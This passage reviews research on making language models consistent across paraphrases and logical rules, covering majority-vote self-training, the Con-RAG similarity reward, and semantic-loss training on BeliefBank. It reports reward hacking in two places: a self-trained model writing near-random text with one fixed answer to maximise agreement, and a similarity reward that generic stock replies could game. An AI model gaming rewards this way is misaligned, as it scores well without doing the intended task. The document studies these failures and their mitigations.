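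The model can't have learned much about pronouns or word meanings from so few questions about causes and effects. It more likely learned something general about answering this kind of prompt, such as paying attention to the listed options. BERT may have made a similar adjustment when it trained on short factual sentences. Such an adjustment helps on any dataset in the same format, but it may not make the model more consistent when a user asks an ordinary question with no options.

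Four of the datasets have enough prompts to test on new wordings. For RTE, the researchers trained on five prompts and tested on five others. For each round of ANLI, they held out five prompts and trained on five or ten of the rest. Agreement and F1 generally improved on the held-out prompts. Using more training prompts usually helped, although the third round of ANLI showed a small decrease with ten.

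They also looked for collapse inside the model by comparing its internal states just before it answers. After training, different prompts for the same item produced more similar states on 10 of the 11 datasets. On RTE and ANLI, the states for items with different correct labels stayed at least as far apart as before, which wouldn't happen if the model had stopped distinguishing between those items.

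### Failures on WiC, WSC and CB

In the WiC task, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Training raised Qwen's agreement on this task from 85.0% to 87.0%, but its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Both changes were larger for Llama, whose agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

Qwen's failure is explained by its majority answers before training. The prompts produced a majority for 99.6% of the WiC validation questions, but those answers had an F1 of only 1.2. WiC has two labels, so a score that low almost certainly means that the majority hardly ever chose one of them. Qwen was already close to collapse on this task, and its high agreement came largely from giving the same answer to different questions. Requiring a majority removes questions whose answers vary too much between prompts, but it keeps those where most prompts produce the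 same wrong answer.

The gains on WSC and CB were also negligible. On WSC, agreement rose by 0.9 points and F1 fell by 0.7. On CB, another set of questions about whether one statement follows from another, agreement rose by 3.5 points and F1 barely changed. The majority answers on both were also poor, with an F1 below 40. On all three datasets, swarm distillation had a higher F1 than Flip-Flop Consistency (14.6 against 10.0 on WiC). Averaging keeps some of the probability that minority wordings give to other answers, whereas voting discards it. Discarding it does little harm when the majority is right, but the majority was often wrong on these datasets.

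### How training reinforces a wrong majority

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because the model that supplies the votes changes as it trains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. They sampled the answers randomly from one wording of each problem rather than several, but the training signal is the same kind of pseudo-label.

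Training on the majority answer at first worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On one of the three training sets, however, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training with correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem, which earns the highest possible reward because all 32 answers agree. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of labelled problems to decide when.

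Suppose 12 of the 32 answers to a question give the same wrong number, 10 are right and the other 10 are all different. The 12 wrong answers get a reward and the 10 right answers get none, so the wrong number becomes more likely in the next round and its majority grows. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. In an extreme case from *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on competition problems for which nearly all of its majority answers were wrong. The share of its answers that matched the majority rose towards 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero.

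*Co-rewarding* (2025) rephrases each question and uses the majority answer to each version as the pseudo-label for the other, so that the model's errors on one wording don't simply reinforce themselves. In the same experiments, training with ordinary majority voting collapsed, and in one case the model gave "0" as its final answer after correct reasoning steps. Training on both versions of each question with ordinary voting typically did worse than *Co-rewarding*, so the extra wordings alone don't explain the gain.

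A wrong majority answer doesn't always harm training, though. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the harm depends on whether the errors on different questions are related. Unrelated errors push the weights in unrelated directions, so they largely cancel out over a batch of questions. Changing up to 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction of training intact, but changing the same share according to a common rule destroyed it.

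This could explain why the results on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text, differed so much from those on WiC. Qwen's prompts reached a majority on only 68% of the HellaSwag validation questions, and the majority answers had an F1 of 37.8. Training still raised F1 from 35.4 to 70.3. HellaSwag has four options in an order that carries no meaning, so wrong votes may have been fairly scattered among them, whereas on WiC nearly all wrong votes favoured the same label. Hejabi and colleagues did not measure how the errors were related, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

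Training on majority answers can also make a model more accurate than its original majority vote. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) gave a frozen copy of a model a solution that reached the majority answer, then used that copy to correct the model's own attempts token by token. Accuracy on maths and science problems rose by up to 12 points, and the majority vote also became more accurate. Success seems to depend on what the model already knows. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models with extensive maths and science pretraining improved on new problems when rewards came from their own outputs, but Llama models without that pretraining did not.

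None of these experiments tested recall of facts. Hejabi and colleagues used only models with 3 billion weights and questions with a fixed list of answers, mostly about inference and common sense. Free-text answers would need an extra step to decide which ones count as the same vote. Wrong answers may also agree with each other more often on factual questions than in arithmetic. BERT-large, for example, named Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger and, under one wording, of iCloud. If a model tends to name the best-known company when it hasn't learned the answer, its wrong votes will tend to agree, and adding more wordings won't correct them.

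## Rewarding similar answers to paraphrased questions

Majority voting needs a rule for which answers count as the same, and such a rule is hard to write for free text. Con-RAG, a method introduced in October 2025 and since revised, instead rewards each answer for resembling the answers to other wordings of the same question. Researchers at the US bank Capital One and the University of Maryland describe it in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025). They aim to improve systems such as a customer-service assistant that fetches documents and then gives different instructions depending on whether a customer asks to "close" or "shut down" a savings account.

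### Inconsistent documents and inconsistent reading

In a retrieval system, a retriever searches for documents, and a language model called the generator reads them and writes the answer. Rewording a question can change which documents the retriever returns. It can also change what the generator writes even when the documents stay the same.

To separate the two, the researchers tested each paraphrase set twice. First, the model answered each of five wordings using five Wikipedia passages retrieved for that wording. Then it answered all five using the passages retrieved for the original question. In both tests, a larger model judged whether pairs of answers gave the same information, and consistency is the share of pairs that did. The researchers also measured document overlap, the number of passages retrieved for both of two wordings divided by the number of different passages retrieved for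 the two combined. If two wordings share two of their five passages, there are eight different passages in total, so the overlap is 2/8, or 25%.

These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B before any training. ELI5 and Natural Questions require long answers here, and the other four datasets require short ones.

| Dataset | Document overlap | Consistency, own documents | Consistency, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
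| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| ELI5 | 27.1% | 62.8% | 74.2% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% |

Two wordings of a question that share two or three of their five passages have an overlap of roughly 32.5%. Giving every wording the same passages removed about half of the inconsistency on TriviaQA. On the other datasets it removed between 25% and 42%, so most of the inconsistency remained even when the model read identical passages.

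On Natural Questions, consistency was 41.5% for questions whose paraphrases retrieved documents with less than 20% overlap, and 64.9% for those with more than 50% overlap. The difference seems to come from the documents rather than from the difficulty of the questions, because the two groups scored almost the same (67.0% and 69.2%) when every wording of a question was given the same documents.

### How similarity becomes a reward

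Con-RAG trains only the generator. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning from 2024 that compares a model's answers with one another. In the standard version, the model samples g answers to a question, and answer i earns a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the g rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To do so, it adjusts the weights to increase

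(1/g) · Σ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

with the sum running over every token of every answer. Here A is the advantage of the answer that contains the token, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1. Con-RAG sets ε to 0.2, so raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% brings no further benefit, which discourages large jumps. The last term is a penalty of strength β on the KL divergence between the current model π and π₀, a frozen copy from before training.

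GRPO needs one reward per answer, but consistency is a property of two answers. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026), which uses GRPO to make models more consistent in spatial reasoning, calls converting pairwise scores into individual rewards the main challenge. Con-RAG takes an average. With n wordings and g sampled answers to each, the reward for the jth answer to wording i is

rᵢⱼ = Σ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ) / ( (n − 1) · g ),

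where sim measures the similarity of two answers and the sum runs over every answer oᵤₘ to the other wordings. An answer gets no credit for matching other answers to its own wording. Kim and Kang (2026), in *CPC-GRPO*, also reward agreement across prompts without using reference answers, and they list a similar exclusion among the design choices that matter.

Suppose the model samples two answers to each of four wordings of the question about *Seinfeld*, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. The advantages come from comparing answers to the same wording.

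| Wording | Sampled answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NBC, ABC | 0.67, 0.33 | +1, −1 |
| 2 | NBC, NBC | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | NBC, NBC | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | ABC, ABC | 0.17, 0.17 | 0, 0 |

Training makes NBC more likely under wording 1. The answers to wording 4 most need correcting, but this step doesn't improve them because both sampled answers earned the same low reward. They can improve only if the model later samples NBC for that wording, or if learning from the other wordings carries over. If ABC had been the most common answer across the set, training would have favored ABC, so replacing the vote with a similarity score doesn't remove the risk of reinforcing a wrong majority answer.

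Con-RAG samples four answers to each of six wordings of a question. Comparing each of the 24 answers with the 20 answers to other wordings would take 480 comparisons per question. To save time, the software picks three other wordings at random for each answer and compares it with one answer to each, making 72 comparisons in total. The resulting estimate is noisier but right on average. On Natural Questions, going from one comparison per answer to 25 raised judged accuracy only from 60% to 63% and left consistency at about 60%. Making fewer comparisons doesn't reduce the work of generating the 24 answers.

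### What word overlap rewards

The researchers measure similarity with BLEU, a score from machine translation. In its simplest form, BLEU is the share of words in one answer that also appear in the other, reduced if the first answer is shorter. Con-RAG uses this form for short answers. For long answers, it also counts matching pairs of adjacent words.

Like ROUGE-1, BLEU does not measure meaning. A model trained on this reward could learn to repeat the same phrases without making its answers factually consistent, or it could lose reward for a good rewording.

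The main reason to use BLEU is that it takes almost no computation, and training needs hundreds of comparisons at every step. The researchers also tried BERTScore, which runs another model for every comparison and raised the power drawn by the graphics processors by 37%. On Natural Questions, switching from BLEU to BERTScore lowered the word overlap between answers from 22.8% to 18.5%, but judged consistency stayed about the same (60.1%, against 59.3% with BLEU), as did judged accuracy (60%, against 59%). The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on pushing the model towards identical phrasing.

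### Short answers with an accuracy reward

For the four short-answer datasets, the researchers added a second, equally weighted reward for F1 word overlap with the correct answer, so the main results come from training on correctness as well as consistency. The supervised baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrased questions paired with the datasets' own answers, a comparison the Chain of Guidance experiments lacked. Consistency in this table is end-to-end, meaning the system retrieves documents separately for each wording of a question.

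| Model and dataset | Exact match: untrained | Supervised | Con-RAG | Consistency: untrained | Supervised | Con-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA | 56.0% | 24.0% | 77.0% | 77.8% | 58.2% | 91.3% |
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA | 37.0% | 39.7% | 45.0% | 62.5% | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama 8B, MuSiQue | 8.0% | 22.0% | 23.0% | 48.2% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Llama 8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.0% | 33.0% | 39.0% | 65.5% | 66.2% | 77.8% |
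| Qwen 3B, TriviaQA | 42.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 72.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 3B, HotpotQA | 20.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 63.6% | 77.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 3B, MuSiQue | 4.0% | 25.0% | 27.0% | 49.5% | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen 3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 13.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 62.6% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Con-RAG improved both scores in all eight cases, but some of the gain in accuracy came from changes in format. Exact match counts a right answer as wrong if it has extra words around it. On TriviaQA, Llama's exact match rose by 21 points, but the share of outputs that contained the right answer anywhere rose by only 9 points, from 74% to 83%. The other 12 points came from stating answers more exactly.

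In five of the eight cases, supervised fine-tuning achieved between 72% and 94% of Con-RAG's gain in consistency. It did badly on TriviaQA with both models and barely helped Llama on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The researchers attribute its weakness to training on only one form of the answer, which penalizes "16 November 2025" if the reference puts the month first. This can't fully explain the TriviaQA results, where the share of Llama's outputs that contained the right answer fell from 74% to 29%. That drop looks more like the result of a failed training run than a fair measure of the method.

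An ablation with Qwen on TriviaQA tested the two rewards separately.

| Reward | Exact match | Right answer anywhere | Consistency, own documents | Consistency, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% | 87.5% |
| Similarity only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% | 84.1% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% | 89.5% |

The similarity reward improved consistency more than the accuracy reward did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The researchers cite the rise in exact match from 42.0% to 51.5% as evidence that training for consistency also makes a model more accurate. But the share of outputs containing the right answer rose by only one point, so most of that gain also seems to come from tidier answers. The run also made some use of reference answers, because the model that wrote the short-answer paraphrases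 had the correct answer in its prompt.

Training the generator can't change what the retriever fetches. After Con-RAG training, Llama's consistency on MuSiQue was 92.7% when every paraphrase of a question came with the same documents, but 72.3% when the retriever fetched documents separately for each paraphrase. Differences in the documents account for most of the remaining inconsistency on MuSiQue, and the researchers suggest training the retriever as well.

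### The number of test questions

The paper doesn't state how many questions each score is based on. Nearly all the accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per dataset. If so, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly plus or minus 10 percentage points. The paper gives no error bars, and the researchers answered in the attached checklist that statistical significance doesn't apply to their setting.

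A gain of 21 points on TriviaQA is too large to explain by chance, even with 100 questions. A difference of two to four points in accuracy could be chance, because it amounts to two to four questions. The consistency scores are probably steadier, since each question supplies ten pairs of answers. But pairs from the same question tend to agree or disagree together, so they provide less information than ten independent observations.

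For Qwen, a baseline that adds worked examples to the prompt has the same accuracy and word-overlap scores as the ordinary system on all five datasets in the comparison, yet its judged consistency differs by up to 2.8 points. Either someone copied the wrong numbers into the table, or the judge gave different verdicts on the same answers.

### Long answers without reference answers

For ELI5 and Natural Questions, the researchers dropped the accuracy reward and trained on similarity alone, with β set to 0.05. Training capped each answer at 64 tokens, or about 50 words, so even the "long" answers were fairly short. In the Llama 8B results below, a larger Llama model judged both accuracy and consistency.

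| Test set and training | Judged accuracy | Consistency, own documents | Consistency, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5, untrained | 74% | 62.8% | 74.2% |
| ELI5, supervised | 51% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| ELI5, Con-RAG | 78% | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| ELI5, Con-RAG trained on Natural Questions | 74% | 69.5% | 77.6% |
| Natural Questions, untrained | 61% | 53.2% | 68.2% |
| Natural Questions, GRPO towards the reference | 52% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
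| Natural Questions, Con-RAG | 59% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
| Natural Questions, Con-RAG trained on ELI5 | 57% | 56.8% | 72.1% |

Consistency rose by 9.9 points on ELI5 and 6.1 on Natural Questions. Judged accuracy rose by four points on one dataset and fell by two on the other. With about 100 questions, these differences are compatible with no change on either. The result is still useful because training a model only for consistency could easily have made it much less accurate.

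When the researchers ran standard GRPO on Natural Questions with a reward for word overlap with the reference answers, both judged accuracy and consistency fell below their levels without training. Many different explanations can answer an open question well, so a single reference answer is a poor target.

The researchers also used Qwen on ELI5 to compare Con-RAG with two of the methods that fine-tune on selected answers. Consistency rose from 35.3% before training to 42.8% after Con-RAG, but fell to 20.4% after Chain of Guidance and 25.5% after consistency alignment. Both methods had raised consistency in their inventors' experiments, and Raj and colleagues saw a gain on ELI5. The conflicting results may come from the retrieval setting, the smaller model or less careful tuning, but one comparison on one dataset isn't enough to tell which.

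Qwen's judged accuracy on ELI5 rose from 38% to 58%, a much larger gain than Llama's, but this figure seems unreliable. Sampling answers from the untrained model with a little randomness, instead of always taking the most probable token, alone raised it to 52%. In another run, the researchers rewarded answers only for matching word for word. Sampled answers of this length should almost never match, so that reward should have changed the model very little, yet judged accuracy was 49%.

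### Keeping the answers from becoming generic

The similarity reward never compares answers to different questions, so a model that replied "It depends on several factors" to everything would earn the maximum. This is another case of collapse. It is also an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The KL penalty discourages this because a model that gives one stock reply has moved far from its original behavior. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same penalty, together with a reward for informative answers, to prevent overly generic ones.

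It is unclear how much the penalty contributes, because the Con-RAG researchers don't report long-answer runs at other strengths. They say the consistency reward keeps rising as β falls, so it can't be used to choose β, and they recommend using judged accuracy on a small set of held-out questions instead. They also treat rising word overlap between answers as a warning sign when judged consistency or accuracy falls. This happened with supervised fine-tuning on Natural Questions, where word overlap rose from 14.2% to 37.1% while judged consistency fell to 36.2% and accuracy to 22%. Con-RAG raised both word overlap and judged consistency, but the trained model could still be leaving out details. That would leave fewer details on which its answers could differ, and neither the overlap score nor a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy would necessarily reveal it.

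The KL penalty also doesn't prevent answers that are specific, consistent and wrong. The researchers accept that Con-RAG can produce these, but prefer them to answers that are both wrong and inconsistent. That preference is debatable, since inconsistent answers at least give users a reason to doubt them. The researchers argue more convincingly that a correct answer is more likely than an invented one to recur across different wordings and documents. Retrieval should help, because wordings that fetch different passages give the model partly independent evidence, which it doesn't have when it answers from memory. But a model can also earn the reward by relying less on the documents and answering from memory every time. The experiments measure whether answers agree and whether they are right, but not whether the fetched passages support them.

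### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

The researchers tested whether Con-RAG had taught the model a stock of safe replies suited to one dataset, which would make accuracy drop sharply on another. They trained Llama on each of the two long-answer datasets and tested it on the other. The model trained on Natural Questions kept about two thirds of the consistency gain on ELI5, and its judged accuracy equaled the untrained model's. The model trained on ELI5 kept about 60% of the gain on Natural Questions, but its accuracy was four points below the untrained model's.

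These results make a severe collapse unlikely, but they only cover transfer to a new but similar dataset. Both tests used long answers, the same retriever and the same copy of Wikipedia, and the same model wrote the paraphrases for both datasets. A company's internal documents, or paraphrases written by its customers, would be a harder test.

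## Training on facts together with what they imply

A model can give the same answer to every wording of a question and still contradict itself when asked a different question. Logical consistency is how well a model's answers to different questions fit together. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Macaw, a 2021 question-answering model. Macaw answered "yes" when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but "no" when asked whether a sparrow has feet. These questions aren't paraphrases, so a loss that compares answers to different wordings of one question never compares these answers.

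Fine-tuning on a fact database doesn't remove such contradictions by itself, because the loss treats each entry separately. Suppose the database marks "an albatross is a bird" as true, and the model gives that statement a 0.9 probability of being true. The loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, whether the model gives "an albatross is not a bird" a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Training can also lower the loss by raising the probability of "true" for statements about albatrosses in general, which makes the contradiction worse.

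Larger models have the same fault. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report that Llama 2 70B called both "an albatross is an organism" and "an albatross is not an organism" true.

### Negation, implication and reverse implication

Calanzone and colleagues test three kinds of logical consistency:

1. Negation: the model should accept exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird".
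2. Implication: if the model accepts "an albatross is a bird", it should also accept "an albatross is an animal".
3. Reverse implication: if it accepts "an albatross is not an animal", it should also accept "an albatross is not a bird".

A model that always met the first two requirements would automatically meet the third. But the negated sentences are separate inputs, so a model can get the plain versions right and the negated ones wrong.

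Llama 2 70B accepted both that an albatross is an animal and that it is a virus, which breaks an implication. The paper's example of a reverse failure is less convincing. The model rejected "an albatross is not a living thing" but accepted "an albatross is not an organism". Under the paper's definition, the rule applies only when the model accepts the first statement, so these answers don't break it. The example shows another negation failure, since the model also accepted that an albatross is an organism.

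### BeliefBank

Testing these properties requires a collection of facts and the rules that connect them. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built one from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. They chose 121 general concepts, turned ConceptNet's entries about them into rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", and removed false rules by hand. They also assumed that neighbouring categories in a taxonomy exclude each other, so that nothing is both a dog and a bird. This gave 1,836 implications and 388 exclusions.

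Kassner and colleagues then picked 85 animals and plants, such as the poodle, and labelled by hand only the facts that no other fact implied. The rules supplied the remaining labels, bringing the total to more than 12,500 short statements. They call the labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions. A rule that birds can fly, for example, fails for penguins. They used a further 1,072 facts about seven other entities for tuning or training.

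The logical consistency score is the share of applicable rules that the model's answers satisfy. A rule applies only if the model accepts its condition. For example, the rules might say that a dog is a mammal, has a tail and is not a bird. If a model accepts that a poodle is a dog but gets the tail wrong, it satisfies two of the three rules and scores 67%. A model that rejects every statement breaks no implications, and one that accepts every statement breaks only the exclusions, such as the rule that a dog is not a bird. Both are forms of collapse, so the score should be reported with a measure of accuracy, usually F1 on the true statements because most statements in BeliefBank are false.

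Macaw mostly erred by accepting false statements, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

### Repairing the answers with a solver

Kassner and colleagues corrected Macaw's answers without changing its parameters. They assigned a weight to each answer, based on Macaw's confidence, and to each rule, then used a MaxSAT solver to find the set of answers with the smallest total weight of broken rules and overruled answers. F1 rose from 69.3 to 85.8 and logical consistency from 72.5% to 96.0%.

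The solver also made new mistakes. Kassner and colleagues had added weaker rules that run backwards, to discourage it from satisfying the rules by rejecting everything. One such rule was that anything with a tail is a dog, a cat or another tailed animal. Macaw correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but it accepted that rats have tails and catch mice. So many weak rules linked facts like these to being a cat that the solver reversed Macaw's answer and accepted "a rat is a cat".

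Hand-made rules also cover only the topics that somebody has written rules for. ConCoRD, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, replaces them with a classifier that estimates whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

- Capital of Afghanistan: Tbilisi 0.6, Kabul 0.4
- Capital of Georgia: Tbilisi 0.9, Batumi 0.1

The classifier is 80% sure that Tbilisi can't be the capital of both. Each pair of answers gets a score, which is the product of the odds p/(1 − p) of the two answers, multiplied by 1 − 0.8 if the pair contains the contradiction. Tbilisi for both scores 1.5 × 9 × 0.2 = 2.7, while Kabul and Tbilisi score 0.67 × 9 = 6. The solver therefore changes the first answer to Kabul. (The full method also has a setting for how far to trust the model and how far to trust the classifier.)

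ConCoRD raised the F1 of Macaw-Large (770 million weights) on BeliefBank from 83.1 to 91.4 and its logical consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. Using BeliefBank's own rules instead of the classifier's estimates gave slightly higher logical consistency (93.4%) but an F1 of only 86.2. Discarding doubtful relations may therefore work better than enforcing every rule.

ConCoRD must run the classifier and the solver every time the model answers. It also reconciles only the answers within one batch, so a question asked alone later can still get an answer that contradicts an earlier one.

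### The semantic loss

Training on the rules themselves could avoid both problems, but a solver's output jumps from one answer to another, so it provides no useful gradient. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced a smooth alternative, the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds, given the model's current probabilities. It was first used for tasks such as classifying images, where the rule was that exactly one label applies.

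Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal". Suppose the model accepts "a daffodil is a flower" with a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" with a probability of 0.6. There are four combinations of verdicts:

| Flower | Mortal | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | holds |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | broken |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | holds |
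| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | holds |

The rule holds with a probability of 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.64, and the loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. In general,

L = −log Σ Π p(z),

where the sum runs over every combination of verdicts that obeys the rule and the product multiplies the probabilities of the verdicts in it. The product treats the verdicts as independent of one another. Calanzone and colleagues note that this assumption can bias what the model learns.

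The loss falls if the model assigns a higher probability to daffodils being mortal, but it also falls if the model assigns a lower probability to their being flowers. At these values, raising the probability of "mortal" by 0.01 raises the probability that the rule holds by 0.009, and lowering the probability of "flower" by 0.01 raises it by 0.004. Training therefore favors both changes at once, and the second makes the model less accurate.

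In an earlier paper, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) prevent this by adding the known facts to the rule. If the database lists a daffodil as a flower, the only combination left is that it is both a flower and mortal.

| Probabilities (flower, mortal) | Loss from the rule alone | Loss with "flower" fixed as true |
|---|---|---|
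| Start: 0.9, 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Accept mortality: 0.9, 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Deny the flower: 0.1, 0.6 | 0.04 | 2.81 |

With the rule alone, denying the flower gives the lowest loss of the three. With the fact fixed, it gives by far the highest.

The fixed version's starting loss of 0.62 is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6, which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on two database entries, "a daffodil is a flower" and "a daffodil is mortal". So when a condition is known to be true, the method infers the conclusion and trains the model on both. If the database lists the condition as false, the conclusion cancels out of the formula and the model learns only to reject the condition.

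### Compiling the rules

Adding up combinations gets slow when a rule links many statements, because n statements have 2ⁿ combinations of verdicts. Calanzone and colleagues use software that compiles each rule into a circuit, a compact sequence of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. For example, suppose that being a bird and breathing each imply being an animal. Five of the eight combinations obey both rules, but their total simplifies to

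p(animal) + (1 − p(animal)) · (1 − p(bird)) · (1 − p(breathes)).

With probabilities of 0.7 for "animal", 0.9 for "bird" and 0.8 for "breathes", the total probability of the permitted combinations is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.706. If ten properties implied "animal" instead of two, there would be 1,025 permitted combinations, but the formula would gain only eight factors. On BeliefBank, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

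### Results against ordinary fine-tuning and ConCoRD

Calanzone and colleagues call models trained this way LoCo-LMs (logically consistent language models). They first trained Macaw-Large on BeliefBank's 1,072 facts about seven entities and tested it on the other 85 entities. Of the training facts, 796 appear as conditions in the rules and 276 only as conclusions. In some runs, they trained the model on only the conditions and the rules, then tested whether it got the conclusions right for new entities. In others, they trained it on a random sample of all the facts.

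| Training facts | Method | F1, conditions | F1, conclusions | F1, all | Logical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 52 | 90 | 81 | 83% |
| None | ConCoRD | – | – | 91 | 91% |
| 796 conditions | Ordinary | 13 | 1 | 3 | 72% |
| 796 conditions | LoCo-LM | 79 | 98 | 96 | 99% |
| 5% of all facts | Ordinary | 23 | 78 | 72 | 82% |
| 5% of all facts | LoCo-LM | 67 | 83 | 81 | 92% |
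| 10% of all facts | Ordinary | 55 | 97 | 91 | 90% |
| 10% of all facts | LoCo-LM | 45 | 97 | 89 | 93% |
| 75% of all facts | Ordinary | 85 | 99 | 97 | 98% |
| 75% of all facts | LoCo-LM | 79 | 99 | 95 | 98% |

When trained on the conditions alone, the LoCo-LM beat ConCoRD on both measures. It also answered the questions faster, in 2,405 seconds against 3,669, because it needs no classifier or solver. But ConCoRD used the 1,072 facts only to choose its settings, while the LoCo-LM trained on most of them.

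Ordinary fine-tuning on the same conditions produced a model that called nearly everything false, as about 90% of BeliefBank's facts are. This is a weak baseline, since the LoCo-LM also had rules that supplied the conclusions. Ordinary fine-tuning on a random 75% of the facts (about 800) is a fairer comparison because some of those facts are conclusions. Its scores were almost the same as those of the LoCo-LM trained on 796 conditions (97 and 98%, against 96 and 99%). The rules replaced labels for the conclusions but didn't produce a better model.

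The advantage with little data is also narrow. With 5% of the facts, about 54, ordinary fine-tuning made Macaw worse, while the semantic loss raised its logical consistency by nine points and left its overall F1 unchanged. With about 107 facts, the LoCo-LM was three points more consistent than the ordinarily fine-tuned model but already slightly less accurate.

The test favours training on rules because Kassner and colleagues used the same rules to fill in many of the test labels. If a rule has an exception that nobody caught, a model that applies the rule anyway will have its wrong answer marked correct. Kassner and colleagues' solver could overrule a rule when enough other evidence opposed it, but the semantic loss treats every rule as certain.

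### Rules that training left out

In their second experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on each type of rule separately, then on all of them together. The "implication" version holds the known facts fixed, as in the daffodil example. In the table, the model's own answers determine which rules apply. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 52 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 52 equally likely tokens.

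| Model | F1 | Implication | Reverse implication | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 27 | 45% | 48% | 34% | 52.3 |
| Same, reasoning before it answers | 52 | 64% | 67% | 40% | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, untrained | 47 | 31% | 91% | 13% | 44.9 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 21 | 76% | 30% | 10% | 116.9 |
| 7B, negation only | 22 | 14% | 68% | 48% | 62.2 |
| 7B, implication only | 98 | 99% | 52% | 1% | 67.2 |
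| 7B, both together | 75 | 76% | 82% | 82% | 62.2 |

Training on one type of rule did not reliably teach the others. The model trained only on implications had the highest F1, but it gave nearly every statement and its negation the same verdict, as if it ignored the word "not". Training on negation alone lowered implication consistency from 45% to 14%. It also lowered F1 from 27 to 22, although the paper's text describes a gain in accuracy.

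The negation rule can't improve accuracy by itself, because it is symmetrical. If a model gives both "an albatross is a bird" and its negation a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 1.71. It falls to 0.20 if the model rejects the negation with a probability of 0.9, and falls to the same 0.20 if it rejects the true statement instead. (There is also a formal proof that negation consistency does not identify what a model knows.)

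Training on both gave the best balance, with no score below 75. On average, this small model was more consistent than Llama 2 70B. Its F1 was still 23 points lower than with training on implications alone. Calanzone and colleagues recommend training on the types of rule that matter for the intended use, and on all of them when in doubt.

These scores are averages over four pairs of answer words, and the model trained on negation did well with only two of them. It was consistent on 92% of negations when answering "true" or "false" and on 100% when answering "yes" or "no", which appear to be the two formats used in training. Its consistency was only 1% with "correct" or "incorrect" and 0% with "right" or "wrong". The model trained on both types of rule was consistent on 76% to 91% across the four formats.

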